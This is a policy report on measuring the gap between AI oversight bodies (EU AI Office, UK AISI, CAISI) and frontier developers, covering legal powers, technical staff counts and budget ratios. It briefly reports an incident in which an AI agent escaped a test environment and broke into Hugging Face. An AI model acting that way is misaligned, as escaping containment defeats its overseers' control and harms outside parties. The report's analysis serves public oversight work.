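# Measuring the technical capacity gap between AI regulators and AI developers

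## Who oversees frontier AI and what their capacity consists of

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2023 governments have set up public oversight bodies to test these models or supervise the companies, with far less staff and money than the companies have. The capacity gap is the difference between what an oversight body has (staff, money, access to models, legal powers) and a stated standard, which may be what the developers have or what the body's own tasks require. People who argue about the gap often don't say which standard they are using.

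The argument over regulators' capacity sharpened in the summer of 2026. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models, order them to correct breaches and fine them. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the responsible unit at 36 people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted nearly the same number from Chloé Touzet of the civil-society group SaferAI, and a Commission official's figure of 145 for the whole AI Office. These headcounts alone don't show whether the office can do its job.

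### Mandates and legal powers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. It enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. As Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, national authorities police most AI systems, which are products built for a particular use, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on the underlying models. Lawmakers wrote in Recital 162 of the Act that they chose this arrangement to make the best use of expertise at Union level. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public security or democratic processes, and the office has to check whether they do.

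Its powers escalate from demanding information to testing the model. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model and evaluate it, using its own staff or outside experts. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, specifies that this access can include source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the test.

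Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. This condition bears directly on staffing, because the office cannot use the power until somebody has done sound technical work.

The Commission can enforce these powers with fines. Article 101 caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same cap applies whether a company breaks a rule, withholds a document, refuses access or ignores a required measure. (Article 101 has no lower tier for withheld information and refused access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a 1%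 cap for them.) In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an infringement on first examination.

The office prefers to start with dialogue. The Commission's explainer, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes technical compliance dialogues as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This is a sensible way to run a regulator, but it makes its capacity harder to measure because much of its work is not publicly recorded.

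The AI Office's mandate also grew just as enforcement began. Since the amendments of July 2026, Article 75 has made the office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as chatbots, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in that group now report serious incidents to the office. When a national authority suspects an infringement involving one of the group's systems and asks the office to look into it, the office has four months to say whether it will act. Other authorities still oversee AI in their own fields. Under Article 74, for instance, financial supervisors oversee the high-risk AI that banks use in their services, and product-safety authorities oversee AI in the products they already inspect.

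The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments on the results, and researches ways to make models safer. It has no powers of compulsion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and that this arrangement has come under threat. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee called for a separate regulator with the power to pause risky training and block deployment, while UK AISI would continue to supply the technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The government has so far relied on persuasion. In 10 Downing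 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published in December, the Prime Minister asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

CAISI, the United States Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its official name is now CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI", in line with a September 2026 presidential order on federal vocabulary (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Under the mandate described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including their possible backdoors, and is supposed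 to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The mandate includes no power to compel a developer to do anything, so only the AI Office of these three is a regulator, meaning an oversight body with legal powers.

(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "Of the three, only the AI Office is a regulator, meaning an oversight body with legal powers.")

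A regulator's legal powers do not always match its access to models. UK AISI has tested models before release with no right to demand them. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Some of that wait may have fallen before the EU's August powers applied, but an EU official conceded that the problem could recur. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, without needing permission because anyone can download its weights.

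### Capacity, competence and what an observer can see

Capacity means the staff, money, access and powers an oversight body has. Competence means how well it does the tasks in its mandate. Capacity limits competence but does not determine it. A body with thirty good engineers but no model to test will produce little, as will one with full access but nobody who can design a test. Capacity can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the work. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of CAISI.

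Staff, money, access and powers are inputs, and the tests, information requests and decisions they make possible are outputs. The intended outcome is preventing harm to the public. Suppose an institute's engineers find a way round a model's safeguards, the developer repairs the fault, and a criminal who would have used it fails. The test report is an output. The outcome is the failed crime, which also depends on a repair that the institute may have no power to order. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are counting outputs when they credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

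A regulator's effect on outcomes is hard to observe because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Developers also have their own reasons to avoid disasters, so a safe year may have little to do with the regulator. The rarity of serious incidents makes the effect even harder to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious incidents occur at random, once a year on average, and that a good regulator halves the rate. The chance of a year with no incident is then about 37% without the regulator and 61% with it, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the regulator is effective. Over four years, the chance of two incidents or fewer is 24% without the regulator and 68% with it. That is more informative, but by then the models, the companies and the regulator's staff will all have changed.

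So measures of capacity rely on inputs, such as headcount, and outputs, such as the number of decisions, and both can mislead. Headcount shows what a body might be able to do. The number of decisions depends on political will as well as ability. The EU official quoted above also admitted that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on US technology. A body that makes few decisions could therefore be either weak or capable but restrained.

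People who call an oversight body too small may mean that it is smaller than the companies, that it is too small for its tasks, or that it does those tasks badly. These claims need different evidence. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, says that the AI Office's staffing is nowhere near enough to match the risks. That is a claim about need, so it requires an estimate of the office's work rather than a comparison with OpenAI's payroll. The amount of work is also partly a matter of choice. Touzet, for example, advised concentrating the office's limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

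An oversight body's size relative to the companies matters in some situations. Regulators and developers compete for the same engineers, and a company facing a fine can hire experts to attack the regulator's methods. But a body can be far smaller than the companies and still large enough to check their work, since checking a safety test usually takes less labour than building the model. The only way to learn whether it checks well is to examine what it does.

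### Tasks that an assessor can check

"Overseeing frontier AI" is too vague to grade, so an assessor can break the mandates above into more specific tasks and look for evidence on each.

1. Read a developer's safety documentation critically. Developers write these documents about their own models, and the Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A competent reader notices when a claim rests on a weak test, say one that used an earlier version of the model. An assessor could give staff a document with known faults and count how many they find.

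2. Ask for the right missing information. An Article 91 request has to state its purpose and specify what the provider must supply, so whoever drafts it needs to know what records a developer is likely to keep. A request for "information about security testing" invites a brochure. A request for the logs of every run in which an agent reached the open internet is much harder to evade. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

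3. Run or commission a model evaluation. Hiring outsiders does not remove the need for skill inside the office. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, and someone has to judge whether the finished test answers the question. Outsiders are also scarce: Christoph calls the pool of qualified independent evaluators thinner still than the AI Office's own unit. The Commission must weigh any contracts that a candidate has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which may count against some of the people who know these models best.

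4. Interpret an incident. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator would want to know whether the fault lay in the test environment, in the model's training or in the monitoring, because each calls for a different remedy. There is a legal side as well. Four EU lawmakers argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development, while the Commission's spokesman says that they apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. To apply the spokesman's reading, the office would first have to establish what the agent did and whom it affected.

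5. Defend a decision in court. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must disclose its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can, with some exceptions, inspect the unredacted file. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and Recital 169 opens the Commission's other decisions under the Act to review too. An evaluation that persuades colleagues may not survive this, so records of method matter as much as the result. UK AISI and CAISI impose no fines and issue no binding orders to developers, and an assessor should not mark them down for lacking a litigation team.

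## Counting technical staff

An oversight body needs staff who can do these tasks, so most assessments begin with a headcount. This is harder to measure than it looks. In the last days of July 2026, newspapers carried seven different figures for the number of people the EU AI Office had for its work on the AI Act: 145, 71, 38, 37, 36, 35 and 34. Most of these figures were probably right, but the people who gave them were counting different groups, and not all of them explained which.

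### Five choices before the count

An assessor has to settle five things before counting anybody.

1. Fix the date. What matters is the day on which the body had those staff, which can be months before an article or a web page repeats the number.

2. Draw the organisational boundary. CAISI shows how this can go wrong. The three officials whom the White House planned to take over in October 2026 would report to its science director and its cyber director, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed. If they stay on the Commerce Department's payroll, a count of the payroll includes them and a count of the people available to CAISI's managers may not.

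3. Name the function. An oversight body may also fund research, write standards or promote the use of AI. Anyone asking whether it can test a model should leave those people out. Anyone asking whether it can impose a fine should add the lawyers.

4. Define "technical". This is the hardest choice, and the next part of this section deals with it.

5. Choose the unit: people, posts or full-time equivalents (FTE). Jade Leung is chief technology officer of UK AISI and also, according to the AI Security Institute, the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She is one person in one of the institute's posts, but presumably somewhat less than one FTE there, since Downing Street has some of her time.

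The count should also record vacancies and how long each has lasted. It should record seniority too, because ten recent graduates and ten people who have each run evaluations at an AI company both count as ten. Contractors and secondees (staff on loan from another employer) should be counted separately. CAISI brings in people through both federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists staff on loan from other agencies as another stopgap for the centre. A payroll count can miss contractors, secondees and guest researchers, though they may do much of the work.

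A staff count should record turnover because an average headcount doesn't show it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, telling Congress in July 2026 that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". That may be the only realistic way to hire them, but a body whose staff all serve two-year tours has to replace half of them every year to stay the same size, and each departure takes away knowledge of how a particular developer's systems work.

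### Who counts as technical

In this report, technical staff are people whose main work requires hands-on skill in building, testing or securing AI systems. Personnel records rarely show this directly, so people who count staff either use other information in the records as a proxy or collect the data themselves. They usually do this in one of four ways.

| Definition | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it wrongly leaves out |
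|---|---|---|
| Job title or occupation code | An "IT specialist" who looks after the office network | A model tester whose contract calls her a policy officer |
| Qualification | A science graduate who has managed budgets for fifteen years | A self-taught security researcher |
| Tested skill | A good engineer who now spends the week in meetings | Anyone whose speciality the test does not cover |
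| Task performed | Someone assigned to testing who does it badly | A good engineer in a policy team whom the body could call on |

Job titles are the easiest measure to count and the least reliable. NIST has advertised a post at CAISI as "AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)". The label in brackets is a federal occupation category that also covers people who run networks and help desks. Counting by that label across NIST would include IT support staff, while counting by "research scientist" would depend on how each agency names its jobs.

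Counting staff by their qualifications can also mislead. Matthieu Delescluse has been the permanent head of the AI Office's safety unit since January 2026. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays Politico, he has a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety, having worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and the distribution of EU technology funds. A count of science doctorates would include him, but his doctorate does not add to the number of people who can run a model evaluation. He may still be the manager the unit needed, since somebody has to get decisions through the Commission.

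A practical test comes closest to measuring competence, but it is expensive, staff may resent it, and it goes out of date quickly because AI models change every few months. It makes sense to count technical staff with a cheaper method first, then test a sample of them to check the count.

Assessors who need a cheaper method should count staff by the work they do. They can ask managers which staff spend more than half their working time designing, running or securing tests of AI systems. The choice of definition can easily change the count by more than any real difference between two bodies. In a hypothetical unit of 40 people, 30 have technical degrees, 24 have technical job titles, 18 spend most of the week on hands-on work and 12 pass a practical test. The unit's director could truthfully publish any of these four numbers, so another body with 20 technical staff could look either larger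 or smaller than the unit.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that the Defense Department had not defined or identified its AI workforce. The department had begun to write AI work roles, which describe a job by its tasks and required skills, and planned to tag its personnel records with them. It had not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps or set a timetable for them. The GAO warned that without a definition, the department could not assess its current AI workforce or forecast the one it would need.

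An AI oversight body can count its technical staff more easily because it is small. The Defense Department needs database codes to find its AI specialists, while the head of a 38-person unit knows what everybody does and could classify them all in an afternoon.

### The EU AI Office in the summer of 2026

The most complete figures come from the Commission official who spoke to Soares at the end of July. Of the office's 145 staff, 34 worked in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, a total of 72. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two units together, a difference that one departure or one unsigned contract would explain. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a later New York Times figure of about 40 people in the AI safety unit.

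| Number | Date (2026) | Given by | Group counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 30 July | Commission official, in Soares | The whole office, in six teams |
| 34 | 30 July | The same official | Regulation and compliance |
| 38 | 30 July | The same official | AI safety |
| 71 | Late July | Politis | Those two units together |
| About 35 | 30 July | Chloé Touzet, in Soares | People who "work on enforcement" |
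| 36 | 28 July | Stan | The unit that evaluates models |
| 37 | Late July | tportal | Unit A3, which oversees the most advanced models |
| About 40 | Late September | New York Times, in Uuk | AI safety |

The figure of 145 covers the whole office, including four teams outside the two units responsible for compliance and AI safety, so it is unsuitable for nearly any purpose other than measuring the office's size. The relevant unit for measuring the capacity to evaluate a model is AI safety, also known as A3. The figures of 36, 37, 38 and 40 all seem to describe this unit, and the differences between them are too small to matter.

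Touzet's "about 35" is harder to match to a unit, because it lies between the official's figures for the two units and neither is called "enforcement". Her number leaves out the people who would test the model if she meant the compliance unit, or most of those who would run the legal case if she meant the safety unit. The Commission needs both kinds of people to fine a provider for a badly managed systemic risk, so a better starting figure for enforcement is about 72, twice hers. That figure is still rough, because the compliance unit presumably spends part of its time on rules unrelated to frontier models, and the lawyers who defend the Commission's decisions in court work in its central Legal Service, outside the office.

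None of these is a count of technical staff. The closest is a parliamentary reply that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, gave before the August powers took effect. She said the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A majority of 41 is 21, so the unit had at least 21 people with technical backgrounds. She described their backgrounds rather than their current work, so the number who spend most of the week testing models could be lower. Her answer also did not cover any technical staff in the compliance unit, which may have a few.

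Earlier figures give a rough idea of turnover. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have made at least 160 if nobody left. The following July it had 145. If it started with exactly 125, it grew by 20. That could reflect slow hiring, for example if it hired 20 people and lost none, or poor retention, if it hired all 35 and lost 15. Transformer found from public LinkedIn profiles that at least two people left for UK AISI during 2025.

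The 2025 headcount also did not show which posts were vacant. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the whole office ran it. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since taken it. Advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, slow recruitment and a rule that staff must be EU citizens made hiring harder. An assessor should record the cause of each vacancy, because a larger budget alone will not fill a post that lacks candidates.

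The office can also call on people outside it. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports its supervisory work, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps the Commission department to which the office belongs. Counting these outside advisers on the panel as 60 staff would nearly double the headcount of the two units and overstate the office's capacity. The panel should go in a separate column, with the number of days its members actually work.

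### Proposed, funded and filled posts

Soares reported on 30 July that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, which depended on the EU's budget for 2027. A day later, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was "now expanding" the office with 38 more people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Readers could have concluded that the two units had grown by half that week. The AI safety team also already had 38 people, so the proposed and existing staff are easy to confuse.

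Officials propose a post, the budget authority funds it, the body advertises it, and a person accepts and starts, then takes some weeks or months to become useful. These stages do not always come in this order. Politis reports that the Commission had already advertised contract positions in the two units that summer, while it expected about 40 additional positions to become available during 2027. An advertisement is therefore weak evidence of a funded vacancy, since a body may be collecting candidates for posts it hopes to get.

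If all the proposed posts went to the two units, their staff would rise from 72 to 110. Counting those posts as filled in July would therefore have overstated the units' staff by 53% and the whole office's by 26%. Politicians' calls for more staff are an even worse guide to how many people work there. For example, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, demanded at least 200 people in the two units.

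Budget documents can show past, estimated and requested staffing separately. In a paper for a July hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) listed 24 FTEs for the White House science office in 2025, an estimated 33 in 2026 and a request for 33 in 2027. The office is not an AI oversight body, but an assessor should ask for the same breakdown. It shows that the request would add nobody to the 2026 estimate, and that the growth from 24 to 33 depends on hiring that the office may not have finished.

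### UK AISI

According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in August 2025 that it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them (about 36%) technical. By June 2026, AISI was advertising "100+ technical staff" on its website, but it did not give its total staff alongside that figure.

The number of technical staff has probably grown, but it is hard to tell by how much, because "about 90" and "100+" are both round figures and the website does not date its count or define "technical". Dividing 100 by 250 to get a share for 2026 would combine figures from different years. The institute does list its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so it evidently does not count everyone who works on AI as technical.

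In costing a larger CAISI, IFP assumed six to ten technical staff for every member of support staff, and described this as in line with comparable organisations, including UK AISI. If everyone at the institute were either technical or support, a ratio of six to one would mean about 214 technical people out of 250, but the institute claimed 90. Both figures could be true if IFP left policy staff out of the ratio. The 90 technical people would then go with 9 to 15 support staff, and the remaining 145 or so would do policy, strategy and other work. It is unclear whether IFP meant this. Someone who copied the ratio into a plan for another oversight body without checking whom it covers could get the number of technical staff wrong by a factor of two.

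The AI Office and UK AISI are best compared by the number of technical staff who work on frontier models. The published figures are at least 21 people at the AI Office and about 100 at UK AISI. The real difference may be smaller, because the AI Office figure is a minimum and the UK AISI figure covers research on safeguards and alignment as well as testing. Comparing 145 with 250 would make the two bodies look much closer than they are.

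### Estimating CAISI's staff

Descriptions of CAISI's size tend not to include a headcount. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has lost staff and lacks a permanent leader, but gives only a budget, not a staff number. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but does not specify whether the comparison used all UK AISI staff or only technical staff. If it used the total of 250, CAISI had fewer than 84 people. If it used only technical staff, the limit would be nearer 33.

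The budget gives another rough estimate. IFP put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the full cost of one technical FTE at about $350,000 a year. It added 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then added 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Total spending is therefore 1.1 × 1.18, or about 1.30, times staff costs. Dividing $15 million by 1.30 leaves about $11.6 million for staff, enough for 33 people. The $10 million that Congress appropriated, without the loan that makes up the rest, would be enough for 22.

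So CAISI probably pays for a few dozen people. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. IFP built its cost model for a future, larger centre and applied a senior engineer's salary to everybody. This overstates the cost of administrators and so understates how many people the budget could pay for. Guest researchers and staff on loan may not appear in the budget. An assessor using this kind of figure should label it as an estimate from spending and replace it as soon as NIST supplies a dated list of staff by type of contract.

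### Earlier counts of technologists in regulators

People were counting technologists at regulators before anyone was enforcing AI law. In April 2020 Brave, the web browser company, published a country-by-country count of technology specialists at the authorities that enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Only a handful of the 28 national authorities had more than ten. The largest authority was the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office, where about 3% of 680 staff, or roughly 20 people, worked on technology problems.

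The count of 20 technical staff is more informative than the 3% share. The British office also handles freedom-of-information complaints, which need few engineers. If it hired more people to deal with them, its technical share would fall even though its ability to investigate a technology company would be the same. Shares are useful for comparing bodies with similar mandates, but the absolute number is a better guide to whether a body can do a particular job.

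The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, repeated the exercise in 2021 under Johnny Ryan, who had also led Brave's work. This time the council compared the authorities' resources with their case records, and reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The comparison improved on a headcount alone, but it could not show that a shortage of specialists had caused the delays, because slow procedures or reluctant leaders would have produced the same backlog.

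In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, reviewed how enforcement agencies in several countries hire and use technologists. The review was a study of practice, not a census, so it is most useful to an assessor for its descriptions of the work technologists do, such as helping lawyers frame requests for information and understand the replies. Technologists who do this work are valuable to a regulator but might not count as technical staff if the definition covers only people who build or test systems. Anyone counting staff at the AI Office will face the same problem, and should probably report these people on a separate line.

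The law now requires some of this counting. Under Article 70 of the AI Act, member states had to report to the Commission on the money and staff of their national AI authorities by August 2025, and must do so every two years after that. The requirement does not cover the AI Office, whose numbers come out piecemeal through journalists and members of parliament. Virkkunen gave her figures in response to a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, about how many officials worked on advanced models.

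He would have got a better answer by asking how many FTE staff in unit A3, on a given date, were spending more than half their time designing, running or securing tests of AI models, by grade and contract type. He could also have asked how many funded posts for this work were vacant, and how many such staff had joined and how many had left in the previous twelve months. The Commission could answer these questions without naming anyone.

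### What to compare with a developer

Headcounts for frontier developers are usually company totals, and they go out of date even faster. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has grown greatly since. Figures for safety staff are rarer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Sixteen people are about 2% of the November 2023 total, and a smaller share of the larger workforce OpenAI had by August 2024.

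The choice between these two numbers can reverse the conclusion. OpenAI's 770 employees outnumber UK AISI's 90 technical staff of August 2025 by almost nine to one, but those 90 are more than five times Kokotajlo's estimate of 16. (The dates do not match, so this is only an illustration.) Most of a developer's employees sell products, run data centres, train models or do the accounts, and an oversight body does not need to match them. But the 16 is too narrow, because it leaves out the people who tested OpenAI's models for misuse or worked on its security. It is also one former employee's estimate.

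A fair comparison matches people who do the same job. The counterparts of a regulator's evaluators are the developer's own evaluators, the engineers who build its safeguards and the outside firms it hires to test its models. A count of employees would miss those firms, and the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting their use, according to the Associated Press. The developer's count should follow the same five choices as the regulator's, including the share of working time that qualifies someone as technical.

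Uuk notes that both companies are preparing to list on the stock market, which may bring better data. American disclosure rules require a listed company to report how many people it employs when that is material to its business, but they do not require it to report how many of them test models for safety. The AI Office is better placed to find that out, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money and computing power. To check whether a company has kept that commitment, the office would have to ask how many such people there are.

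## Comparing oversight budgets with developer spending

Money is the other input people often compare. A spending ratio divides an oversight body's budget by some measure of what developers spend or earn. Because the result is tiny, people usually invert it and quote developers' dollars per oversight dollar. On that basis, four technology companies planned to invest about $48,000 in 2026 for every dollar CAISI had, and Anthropic's revenue was running at about $3,100 for every dollar. Both ratios are calculated correctly, but they differ by a factor of 15 because one counts investment and the other counts revenue. A broader or narrower definition of CAISI's budget could change either ratio by a factor of five.

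### What the oversight bodies have to spend

An oversight body's resources may include an appropriation (the sum a legislature votes for it each year), one-off money such as a loan, free computing or model access, and staff paid by other agencies. Only the appropriation is likely to recur, but the rest can be large. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help to the Genesis Mission, an American government research programme. If an oversight body received such help, an assessor would have to decide whether to value it at list price or at what the body would otherwise have paid. It would also matter that the help came from companies the body was supposed to check. It is safest to list the four kinds of resource separately and state which of them the ratio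 includes.

For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI and "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI, in an explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is part of the $55 million, according to a letter from House members published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

The Institute for Progress counts about $15 million for the same year. It includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government IT, because CAISI could spend the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The total is a reasonable measure of what CAISI had in 2026 but a poor guide to 2027, when the loan is no longer available. CAISI may also have to repay the loan. House Science Committee records show that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed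 an amendment in June covering the "reimbursement of loans" and then withdrew it.

According to IFP, the President requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones. NIST (2026) slides from June show a rise from $11 million to $28 million, but the difference is too small to matter much for a ratio. Either sum would roughly cover the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre needs, but not the $84 million it estimates for a full one. The same request would cut NIST as a whole by $993 million, according to Government Executive (2026), more than half of the $1.85 billion NIST received for 2026. CAISI presumably relies on its parent agency for services such as recruitment and legal advice, so it might have to spend some of its extra money replacing them.

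| Amount for CAISI | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Spent or committed by 30 September |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half the loan | IFP's figure for fiscal 2026 only |
| $27–28 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | Not enacted |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation in a House bill, 2027–2032 | Through committee, not law |
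| $100 million a year | Proposal in a wider House AI bill, 2027–2029 | Not law |

Congress has not yet passed the 2027 spending bill. The House version, *H.R. 8845* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), reached the full House in May. It would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate version was still a committee draft on 12 November, the date on its text (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no figure for CAISI.

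In the meantime, the Energy Department is funded at 2026 levels under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws normally cover every agency whose annual funding bill is late, so CAISI is probably operating on $10 million a year. Without the loan, that is a third less than it had in fiscal 2026.

The $20 million and $100 million figures come from a separate process, authorisation, which allows Congress to spend money later but does not provide any. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because it was "not possible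 right now to know exactly how much money is required". Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. So the $20 million probably reflects that ceiling, and Obernolte proposed the $100 million without a firm estimate.

In late November, Obernolte and his allies still hoped to pass the wider AI bill, which includes $100 million a year for CAISI, before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has told Congress that CAISI needs more resources, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to the Associated Press. A ratio calculated today with the $100 million figure would overstate CAISI's funding tenfold.

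UK AISI's budget is less certain because the recent figures are given relative to CAISI's. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that CAISI's $10 million was about an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. If it was using the $15 million it gave for CAISI elsewhere in the article, the UK figure was a little under $90 million. The two estimates are close enough that an assessor can use $85 million, or about £63 million at $1.35 to the pound, until the figure from the British government's accounts is available.

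The £100 million often cited for UK AISI is its initial funding in 2023. It is well above either estimate of the annual budget, so it probably covered more than one year.

The EU AI Office's €46.5 million (about $55 million) raises a similar problem. Transformer took the figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compared it with UK AISI's initial funding. Transformer did not say how many years the sum covers or whether it includes salaries. The article's staffing figures allow a rough check. Even if all of the roughly 125 staff in autumn 2025 had earned the top advertised salary of $120,000, salaries would have come to $15 million a year, or 27% of the total. So either the office spends most of its money on other things, such as contracts and computing, or the €46.5 million covers several years. Until the Commission clarifies this, the figure should not be used in an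 annual ratio. The figure also appears to cover the whole office, but only about a quarter of the staff in July 2026 worked in the AI safety unit.

### Choosing the developers' figure

Capital spending gives the largest ratio. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Dividing that by $15 million gives a ratio of about 48,000 to 1.

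The four companies' total leaves out two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. They rent much of their computing from companies among the four, so adding their computing bills would count some of the same machines twice. Most of the money pays for equipment that serves customers, including ordinary cloud storage and advertising. Data centres also last for years, while CAISI's budget pays for a single year's work. If the equipment lasted five years on average, the annual cost of the 2026 purchases would be $145 billion and the ratio would fall to about 9,700 to 1.

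Revenue is easier to attribute to one developer. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue run rate had passed $47 billion, which gives a ratio of about 3,100 to 1. A run rate annualizes revenue from a recent short period, often a month, so a fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past twelve months. It also measures revenue rather than spending.

The table shows how much the choice of budget matters. All the ratios are rounded.

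| Oversight money counted | Per dollar, against $725 billion of capital spending | Per dollar, against $47 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI appropriation, $10 million | 72,500 | 4,700 |
| CAISI with loan, $15 million | 48,300 | 3,100 |
| CAISI 2027 request, $27 million | 26,900 | 1,700 |
| All NIST work on AI, $55 million | 13,200 | 850 |
| UK AISI, about $85 million | 8,500 | 550 |

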